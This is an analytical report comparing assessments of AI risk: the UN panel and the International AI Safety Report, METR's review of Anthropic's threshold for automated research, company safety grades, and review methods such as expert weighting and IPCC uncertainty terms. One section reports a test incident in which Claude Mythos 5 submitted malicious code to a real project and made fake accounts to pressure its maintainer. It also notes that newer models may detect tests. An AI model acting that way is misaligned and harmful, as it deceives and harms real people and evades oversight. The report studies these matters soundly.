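The two groups describe similar employment data but draw different conclusions from it. The United Nations panel compares two studies. *Canaries in the coal mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a relative decline of roughly 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. *Large language models, small labor market effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages in Denmark. The panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

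This inference is weak because the comparison involves different groups of workers as well as different countries. Bengio and colleagues report that a national study in the United States, like one in Denmark, found no relationship between AI and overall employment. They report a difference between younger and older workers, not between the two countries. An official who accepts the panel's explanation might study Danish labour-market institutions, while one who accepts the Safety Report's might focus on people entering the workforce. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare workers of the same age in similar occupations in both countries.

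The groups also give different reasons why experts disagree about the future. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement among economists to differing views on whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. The UN panel relies on *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, who asked economists, AI researchers and others about several scenarios. The experts disagreed mostly about what would happen within each scenario. The panel concludes that they differ over how labour markets will absorb AI rather than whether AI will advance.

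Part of this difference comes from the cut-off date, since Karger and colleagues published in March 2026. The time horizon may explain more of it. The panel's main figures from this study are forecasts for 2030, while Bengio and colleagues describe a dispute about what AI will eventually be able to do. Economists could easily agree about the technology in 2030 and still disagree about its eventual capabilities.

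The UN panel gives more numbers. Its lowest forecast, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, is that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years. In its most extreme scenario, economic output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. Acemoglu is also a senior adviser to the Safety Report, so at least one prominent sceptic about AI's economic effects could comment on it.

### The pace of progress

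Both groups rely on the same measurement of the pace of progress. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR timed human experts on software tasks and then tested which of the tasks AI systems could complete. Bengio and colleagues report that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people 30 minutes, and that the length of task AI can complete at that rate has doubled about every seven months. The United Nations panel puts the doubling time at four to seven months.

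The lower end of that range makes a large difference to planning. An eight-hour task is 16 times as long as a 30-minute one, so AI would need four doublings to get from one to the other. That would take 28 months if each doubling took seven months, but only 16 months if each took four.

Newer evidence favoured the faster rate. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 if the trend continued. In the spring of 2026, METR found that a model could complete tasks of just over three hours at the same 80% success rate. At one doubling every seven months, the increase from 30 minutes to three hours would have taken about a year and a half. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which is below the panel's lower figure.

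Mathematics is an even clearer example of how quickly a forecast can go out of date. The Safety Report includes expert forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. The experts gave AI an even chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The UN panel's report, published less than five months after the Safety Report, gives a leading FrontierMath score of 88% in 2026, a level of progress the experts had not expected until after 2030.

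The groups add opposite warnings to similar evidence on whether AI can speed up AI research. Both report that AI agents do better than human researchers on two-hour engineering tasks but worse on eight-hour ones. Bengio and colleagues warn that these tests leave out real obstacles, such as unclear goals and long waits for results, so they may overstate how much AI can help. The UN panel warns that models have improved since the tests, so the results are a minimum. Both warnings are reasonable, but readers who see only one would adjust their expectations in only one direction.

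Bengio and colleagues also show that the forecast depends on who makes it. In a pilot study they report, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI progress will speed up enough to fit six years of advances into two, while superforecasters gave a median of 8%. The UN panel mentions only that "some forecasters" expect acceleration, without giving the estimates or noting the disagreement.

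### Shared people and shared sources

Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the Safety Report and co-chaired the UN panel that wrote the other report. Two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. These three are the only members of the 40-person panel named as contributors to the Safety Report.

The United Nations panel also cites the Safety Report or its 2025 update at eight points. It adopts the Safety Report's term "evidence dilemma", the idea that policymakers must either act before they have good evidence or risk waiting until it is too late. Both reports present this as the central problem for governments, but the panel took the idea from the Safety Report.

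Other syntheses are also linked to the Safety Report. Several of its writers co-authored the Delphi study of 272 experts, and Uuk and colleagues used the report to find studies for their review. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research with editions in 2025 and 2026, also shares contributors with the Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues cite the 2025 edition and name 18 of its authors, five of whom contributed to the Safety Report: Bengio, two senior advisers, a member of the writing group and an adviser to the Chair.

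They cite it first among several sources that raise concerns about loss of control. Some of the same people wrote more than one of the documents listed. It would be safer to treat the Safety Report, the UN report, the Delphi study and the Singapore Consensus as four statements from one partly connected community, though a government that received all four might reasonably think that four bodies had reached similar conclusions.

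### How many independent judges there are

A formula from statistics shows how quickly such connections reduce the value of additional experts. Suppose that n experts estimate the same quantity, that their errors are equally variable, and that ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. The average of their estimates is then only as precise as the average from this number of independent experts:

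effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and 100 experts count as 100. If ρ is 0.3, they count as 100 / 30.7, or about three. Nobody has measured ρ for experts on AI risk, so 0.3 is only an illustration. These are the results for other values:

| Number of experts | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 13.6 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
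| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 272 | 18.7 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many experts take part. A correlation of 0.3 means that 30% of the variation in each expert's error comes from something they all share, such as a misleading study or similar training. Averaging cancels the individual errors but not the shared one. Ten experts whose errors are almost unrelated (ρ = 0.05) therefore give a more reliable average than 272 whose errors are moderately related (ρ = 0.3). Inviting a few people with different training and sources would improve reliability more than adding hundreds from the same field.

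The same formula applies to whole reports. If the errors in two reports have a correlation of 0.5, together they are worth about 1.3 independent reports. On biological weapons, where one group relied on the other's earlier work, the correlation must be close to 1 and the second report adds almost nothing. The formula fits assessment reports only loosely, though, because contributors negotiate a text instead of averaging separate estimates, and a persuasive argument from one member can correct an error that everyone else shares.

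### Whether the overlap is a fault

There are good reasons for the UN panel and the Safety Report to share experts and evidence. Few people understand the most advanced AI systems well, and anyone who appoints a panel will want some of those people on it. If the UN had barred everyone who had worked on the Safety Report, it would have lost relevant expertise. Shared evidence can also be a sign of competence. If METR has the best data on how long AI can work by itself, two careful teams should both use it, and a team that ignored it to look independent would produce a worse report.

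The formula is consistent with this reply, since ρ is the correlation between experts' errors, not their opinions. Astronomers agree almost perfectly about the date of the next eclipse, which is no reason to distrust them. Agreement among experts on AI risk is a problem only if the evidence or assumptions they share are wrong. Astronomers' record of correct predictions suggests that their evidence and assumptions are sound, but experts on AI catastrophes have no such record.

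Overlap in sources limits what a second report can confirm. If two teams interpret the same study in the same way, they are less likely to have misread it, but a flaw in the study would mislead both. Agreement between people with different backgrounds would be stronger evidence, but superforecasters and AI specialists, for example, disagree widely on the chance of a catastrophe.

The two groups share members and sources, which should have pushed them towards the same answer, so their disagreements deserve more attention than their agreements. Bengio helped to lead both groups, yet they differ in how they describe the danger from current systems and how they explain the employment data. Some of these differences come from newer evidence or a different scope. The rest come from judgements that either group could have made the other way, and an official can find these judgements by reading the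 two reports side by side.

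## What second reviewers find in risk assessments by developers and public bodies

Some risk assessments lead to decisions more directly than the international reports do. AI developers, for example, have promised to take extra precautions if their own assessments show that a model has crossed a threshold. The people who write these assessments often have evidence that nobody else has, and they may gain or lose from the conclusion. In a few recent cases, a second party has assessed the same question, so we can ask where the two differed and why.

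### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy sets thresholds at which the company plans to do more to control risk. One of them concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a model would meet this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. Doubling the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the old rate, would also meet it. This second route requires that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

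Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. The public version states that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

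In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but think it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". The two organisations had the same evidence, nearly the same number and the same tentative opinion, but differed over how to describe a number just below the threshold. If the true factor could easily be 25% higher or lower than 1.97, the chance that it exceeds the threshold of two is a little under half, which the public could not infer from "not yet".

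In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. Comparing only the verdicts would show an agreement in February and a dispute in August, although METR and Anthropic were much closer on the evidence in August.

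### Six verdicts on one threshold

METR published its review together with a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is the source of its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The next day, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, compared its public version with Anthropic's policy and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold.

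| Date in 2026 | Who judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, public risk report | The factor is less than 2 |
| 14 August | Anthropic, private version | The factor is just below 2 but plausibly above |
| 5 November | METR | Plausibly crossed by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic, document on its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not met by this model, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
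| 10 November | Anthropic, amended prospectus | Met, because of expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

New evidence explains some of these changes, since METR's October data included models that did not exist in July. The definition of the threshold explains more of them, because under the policy Anthropic can meet it if the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. The 9 November verdict is about one existing model, while the 10 November verdict is about where the company's research is heading, so both can be true.

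The definition also depends on a baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires comparing it with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. If the fastest earlier rate was 20% above the average, for example, 1.9 times the average is only about 1.6 times the fastest rate. A competent reviewer could therefore accept all of METR's figures and still find that Anthropic had not observed a doubling as the policy defines it.

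The kind of work that has become faster also matters. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic also stated that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this figure to infer that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, though others at METR disagree.

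Cotra shows how a figure like 12 could be compatible with a mere doubling of progress. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. But researchers need computing power for experiments too. If labour and experiments matter equally, then

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiments)

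and a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that labour must now be about ten times as productive. The calculation depends on the assumption of equal importance. Still, it is a good reason not to compare one party's speed-up with another's before checking what each has measured.

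### Meeting a threshold by expectation

In its amended prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that much of the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Zinner argues that the policy therefore needs to allow expectations to count, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research that caused it is over. In the first version of the prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. These are good reasons to act on a forecast, but the company does not state which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, so nobody outside can check whether the forecast is reasonable.

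The policy's threshold for automated research had also changed since February, according to Anthropic's August report. Three new versions of the policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July (Anthropic, 2026). A verdict under a revised threshold can differ from an earlier one even if the evidence is the same.

Interests may have played a part too. A company takes on extra work if it declares a threshold met, so it has a reason to place itself just below the threshold in a risk report. In a prospectus, it has a legal reason to disclose risks that investors might later complain about. These incentives would fit the change in wording between August and November, but so would three months of new data. METR took no payment for its assessment, though Anthropic supplied free computing tokens for it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*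 (2026). METR also depends on AI companies for access to their models, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Its public criticism of Anthropic's wording suggests that this did not make it very reluctant to criticize them.

Declaring the threshold met in August might have changed what Anthropic did. Once the threshold is met, the company plans to record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It would have had to start this work about three months sooner. If the rate of progress has doubled, those three months brought about as much progress as six months did before. But in November the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its announcement, so the practical effect is hard to judge.

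### What the redactions hide

METR's staff had unusually good access to Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and saw test scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not try out the unreleased models itself. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

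The main evidence left in public is a combined score from many tests. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficult the test tasks are, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. A second team using only the public evidence could therefore report anything from almost no acceleration to a near tripling of the rate.

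Even the 1.9 depends on scores from models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace. That argument is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included. Here, confidentiality can change whether a reviewer concludes that the faster pace has lasted, as well as how precise the conclusion is.

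Outsiders know least about why progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. This change in the kind of model could have happened without any automated research. METR judges that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. METR's reasons are redacted, as is its analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress.

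It is also impossible to tell whether another reviewer with the same access would agree with METR. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its team was not unanimous, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Analysts with the same data often disagree in such conditions. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

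Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside four companies might escape control, and the companies withheld almost nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text points out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, because they worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Evidence about faster research is probably more sensitive because it also describes how to speed up research.

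### Two analyses of one failed test

In July 2026, during a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reports that no harm resulted.

The first explanations differed in emphasis. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. AISI also admitted two mistakes, according to Cyber Daily. It had accidentally set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more extreme methods, and it had not told them to avoid deceiving people. Even so, AISI had not expected behaviour this severe. Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*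 (2026), was mostly about the need to discuss how to test capable agents safely. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the model "had been deliberately given internet access".

Both then published fuller analyses in October. AISI asked why the model had attacked and what this meant for the oversight of AI agents. It replayed the scenario with changes to test possible causes. One was that the model had thought it was in a simulation, since AISI had been unsure in August how far the agent understood that its actions were real. But when the testers told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

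Anthropic asked what the incident revealed about the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. It had announced that it would assess the transcripts of AISI's test, and in October it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic was judging what the model did, while AISI used replays to investigate why. The two conclusions are compatible, and both leave much of the responsibility with the model.

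The difference in August therefore came mainly from the questions each side asked, and perhaps from self-interest, because each had a reason to draw attention to the other's part in the failure. Self-interest explains the October results less well, because AISI had already admitted its mistakes and Anthropic described its own model more harshly than many critics would have.

The right response depends on the explanation. If the model had merely mistaken reality for a simulation, clearer instructions might have been enough. AISI's replays suggest they would not have been, which favours changes in training and tighter containment. But the replays are themselves simulations, and a model may not believe a tester who says a target is real. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but more often said they were being tested, so they may be safer or just better at recognising a test.

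AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A government that blamed the incident on one company's model, or on one badly designed test, would have reason to reconsider. Both October analyses came from parties with a stake in the answer. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate three other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The agreement gave METR eight weeks, additional transcripts, and access to staff who could share confidential information.

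### Safety grades for the same companies

Some outside groups judge whole companies instead of single reports. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and SaferAI, a French non-profit, both published grades in July 2025. The grades are old, but because they share a date, the passage of time can't explain the differences between them. These are the ranks for the five companies that both groups assessed:

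| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 |

The rank correlation between the two groups' rankings is 0.7, but with only five companies, two random rankings would agree at least this well about 12% of the time. Both groups gave the leading companies poor marks, so a company can rank first without being safe.

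The groups used different criteria. SaferAI scored how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks, based largely on their published safety policies. The Future of Life Institute had a panel of experts grade companies in six areas, including safety policies, harm from current products, plans for controlling much more capable AI, and openness. A company with a fairly good written policy but a weak record elsewhere would do better under SaferAI's method, which may be why Meta is two places higher in SaferAI's ranking.

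This affects some decisions but not others. A customer who wanted the best-rated developer would choose Anthropic under either system, but a regulator who wanted to inspect the lowest-rated of the five first would start with Meta under one system and xAI under the other.

The groups also have some links to other evidence on AI risk. The review of loss of control by Uuk and colleagues has six authors, three of whom list the Future of Life Institute as an affiliation. An official who receives the review and the grades should not treat them as coming from unrelated organisations.

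### Different mandates before any evidence

Public bodies can set different priorities before they review any studies, because their mandates determine which risks they consider. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but only these four are certain to get attention. The four do not include competitive dynamics or power centralization, which the Delphi panel of 272 experts rated among the five most severe risks. These two are harder to assign to one developer. For example, a company cannot detect a race between companies by testing its own model.

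Uuk and colleagues point out that the EU put loss of control on its list before anyone had systematically graded the evidence for it. Their overall verdict was only "weakly plausible", but they do not conclude that the EU should remove it. Risks with complicated causes tend to have weaker evidence than simple ones, even when they are equally dangerous, so Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to demand the same standard of proof for every risk. They also advise against taking resources away from risks with stronger evidence. An agency with a fixed budget can't always follow both pieces of advice, and the one it favours will affect its priorities more than the grade of any single study.

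National institutes have narrower tasks. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. If the institute publishes little about biased hiring software, the reason is its mandate, so readers can't infer how serious the problem is. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also concentrates on national security. When the two jointly tested the hacking skills of the Chinese model Kimi K3, they had separate staff but similar views about which dangers were worth measuring.

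When AISI tests a model with its safety filters off, it measures hazard, whereas a developer's risk report assesses the risk that remains once filters, monitoring and security are in place. AISI could find a model highly capable of cyberattacks while the developer rated the danger low, and both could be right. A government would need AISI's finding to decide how well to protect its networks in case someone removes the safeguards, and the developer's to decide whether to allow the release.

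## Procedures that make a synthesis depend less on its authors

Organisers can make each judgement in a synthesis visible and check how much the verdict depends on it, though they can't remove judgement entirely. The procedures below are in the order an organiser would use them, from writing a plan before the search to making updates after publication. Most of the evidence about them comes from medicine and climate science.

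### Registering a protocol

A protocol is a plan that a review team writes before searching for evidence. The team registers it by posting a dated copy in a public registry. Registration discourages the team from changing its rules, perhaps without noticing, once it sees which studies favour which answer. For a review of AI risk, the protocol should give the exact question, the places to search, the evidence cut-off date, the inclusion criteria and the rule for turning evidence into a verdict. One inclusion criterion might be that a developer's system card counts only if it describes the test well enough for someone else to run it. The team may still change a rule later if it records the date and the reason, so that readers can ask what the verdict would have been under the original rule.

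IPCC's *Background material* (2026) describes traditional literature reviews, many of which lack an explicit protocol, as the dominant way to bring together empirical evidence on climate. Experts prepared the document for a workshop, and the IPCC did not endorse it.

A protocol holds a team to its own choices, but a second team may make different ones. Low and colleagues report that the York and Oregon centres registered short protocols for their reviews of rhBMP-2 on the same day. The short versions contained no detailed methods of analysis, so they left open whether to pool different types of surgery, which became the main difference between the reviews. The centres had also received the patient data more than two months before registering, so the registrations can't prove that either centre chose its methods before it saw the data.

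Hamilton and colleagues repeated ten health reviews, five of which had a registered or published protocol. The new reviewers disagreed with the original ones on 6 of 87 articles in the reviews with protocols and 7 of 98 in those without, or about 7% in both groups. This rough comparison is weak evidence against protocols, because the new reviewers were told not to look at them. But it suggests that teams with protocols described their inclusion criteria no more clearly in the finished review than teams without them.

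The usual remedy for unclear reviews is a reporting checklist such as PRISMA, which lists what a systematic review should report. Nine of the ten teams used PRISMA and the tenth followed Cochrane's own standards, yet about half of their database searches returned noticeably different numbers of records when repeated. Hamilton and colleagues think searches would be easier to repeat if teams routinely reported the details on the PRISMA checklist, such as the exact platform and limits. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and a team can evidently use a checklist without reporting everything on it. Journals and funders may have to require full reporting, since Hamilton and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of review teams made their data public when nobody required it.

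### Two people for each decision

When one person decides which documents to include, the result depends on that person's attention and habits. Two people can instead screen the documents independently, with a document going forward if either accepts it. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a randomised trial in which single screeners missed 13% of relevant studies on average and pairs missed about 3%. If the two screeners' errors were unrelated, pairs would miss about 1.7% (0.13 × 0.13), so some studies are probably hard for anyone to recognise.

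The loss varies a lot between reviews. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, compared earlier tests and found that single screeners missed a median of 5% of studies (range 0 to 58%). A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews*, mentions two other tests of whether the missed studies affect a review's conclusions. The conclusions stayed the same in one test, but in the other, single screening changed them substantially in three of six cases.

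Single screening takes about 60% less time than double screening. At 30 seconds per record, one person could screen the 7,945 records of the AI Risk Repository in about 66 hours, while double screening would take about 165 hours. Some teams save time by double-screening only a sample. *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses* objects that if two people agree on 90% of 500 records, a lone screener could wrongly discard up to 50 of the next 500. A more realistic number is 25, because the lone screener would accept some of the disputed records. Cochrane allows one person to screen titles and abstracts but requires two for full texts.

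Scoring and coding benefit from a second person too. A second coder for the AI Risk Repository could start with a random sample of a few hundred risks. The team should publish the raw agreement and kappa calculated before the coders discuss their differences, because colleagues who have discussed them will agree more than outsiders would.

### Running every reasonable combination of choices

Even when two people apply the same rules perfectly, their verdict can still depend on the choice of rules. In a multiverse analysis, the team lists the choices it could defensibly have made differently, works out the verdict for each combination, and publishes all the verdicts.

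We can recalculate Uuk and colleagues' verdict on situational awareness by hand if we vary only whether a three-to-two split among assessments counts as a majority and whether a study's worst score decides its label.

| | Three to two is a majority | Three to two is roughly equal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst score decides | Weakly implausible | Speculative |
| Majority of scores decides | Speculative | Speculative |

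The published verdict, "weakly implausible", appears in only one of the four combinations, and the other three give "speculative". The other seven properties keep their labels in all four, so readers can see that those verdicts don't depend on these two rules. "Speculative" doesn't have a 75% chance of being right, though, because the combinations may not be equally reasonable and the team could change the proportion by adding options.

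The number of possible analyses doubles with each yes-or-no decision. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with four such decisions, which produce 16 analyses. Ten would produce 1,024. A computer can handle that many if the evidence is numerical, but a team can't write that many versions of a narrative chapter. A team writing an assessment report could still test the three or four choices most likely to matter. If a team wants to average its results, Bartoš and colleagues suggest giving each of K analyses a weight of 1/K, so that the dataset counts only once.

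### A second team for the most important questions

A second team may notice a choice that the first team made without realizing it and so couldn't vary. Aczel and colleagues, who agreed their guidance with 50 experts on research methods, consider one extra analyst enough for many projects whose only aim is to check whether a conclusion is robust. They describe two articles that used the same dataset to test whether a retrieval bag prevents infections after appendix surgery. Both analyses were reasonable, but one found that the bag helps and the other that it doesn't.

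Agreement between two teams is less informative than disagreement. Suppose 74% of competent teams would support a claim, the average share in the large experiment with social science data. Two teams picked at random would both support it 55% of the time, and readers would then have no sign that about a quarter of competent teams would not.

The guidance has three rules that matter especially for a synthesis. The organisers don't reveal which methods or results they expect, the teams don't discuss their analyses until every team has submitted its first report, and the organisers publish every result. The project that commissioned the two reviews of rhBMP-2 went further. Its coordinator handled all questions from the centres, and nobody who reviewed one draft could see the other before publication.

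A second team roughly doubles the cost. It makes most sense when the answer would change a decision and the evidence is fairly evenly balanced, because two teams will probably reach the same answer when it is obvious. Organisers can set up a second expert panel in the same way.

### Weighting experts by their accuracy

When there is too little data to calculate an answer, organisers have to ask experts for estimates. In structured elicitation, they decide in advance how to collect and combine the estimates. In Cooke's method, named after the risk researcher Roger Cooke, experts who do well on test questions get more weight.

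The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values, and should think that the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert judges their own uncertainty correctly, about 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers to 20 questions should fall into the four bands. The expert's accuracy score is

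P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

where N is the number of test questions, pᵢ is the expected share of answers in each band (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), sᵢ is the actual share, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that an expert with perfect judgement of their own uncertainty would do at least this badly by chance.

An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so the method also has an information score, which is higher for narrow ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Here are three invented experts who estimate the chance that a cyberattack will cause $100 billion in losses:

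| Expert | True answers in the four bands | Accuracy | Information | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 9, 7, 2 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 65% | 10% |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | 1% | 40% |
| C | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 0.3 | 34% | 20% |

Expert B gave narrow ranges, but 8 of the 20 true answers fell outside them, when only about 2 should have. B therefore has almost no influence on the weighted estimate, which is about 14%, compared with 23% if all three experts count equally.

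In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 earlier studies, though Cooke had an interest in the result. They calculated weights from some of the test questions and checked them on the others. In 26 studies, the weighted estimates scored higher than the equally weighted ones on a measure that combines accuracy and information. The weighted estimates were less accurate, but they scored higher overall because their ranges were much narrower.

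The method has two problems when applied to AI risk. Organisers can write test questions about next quarter's benchmark scores, but people who answer them well aren't necessarily good at judging catastrophic risks. The weights can also make the result depend on fewer people. In the example, the three experts count for about as much as 1.9 equally weighted ones, so replacing A with another expert could have changed the answer considerably.

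The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is another form of structured elicitation. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. The experts then see everyone's answers without names and discuss the reasons, while a facilitator checks that they all understand the question in the same way. Finally, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree.

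Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. Combined group estimates almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved them further. This is encouraging, but researchers could check those predictions soon afterwards, which they can't do with most forecasts of AI catastrophes. Discussion can also make the estimates of separate panels diverge, so organisers should publish the estimates from before discussion as well as those from after it.

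### Fixed words for uncertainty

An estimate can still lose its meaning when authors put it into words. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out a common vocabulary for the climate panel. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can estimate a probability, they may use these terms:

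| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Each key finding also needs a traceable account, in which the authors describe the evidence, how consistent it is and how they judged it. A critic can then dispute a particular step instead of the whole conclusion. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down their own assessment before the discussion starts. This takes perhaps an hour per finding and is probably the least demanding procedure in this section.

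Authors don't apply the vocabulary consistently. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors from different disciplines and found that physical scientists knew the guidance better than the others and followed it more often. The guidance also lets authors choose different levels of confidence for the same ratings of evidence and agreement. In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, write that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement rather than a process that others could repeat. They recommend basing the statements on systematic reviews where these exist.

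Readers misunderstand the terms as well. Fordham University describes an international study in which most participants took "very likely" to mean a probability of around 70%, although the IPCC means at least 90%. When the researchers added numbers to the words, twice as many participants understood the most extreme terms correctly. Negative terms such as "unlikely" make people think of reasons why an event won't happen, according to *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025). Participants also took "unlikely" to mean that climate scientists disagree with each other, Euronews (2025) reports.

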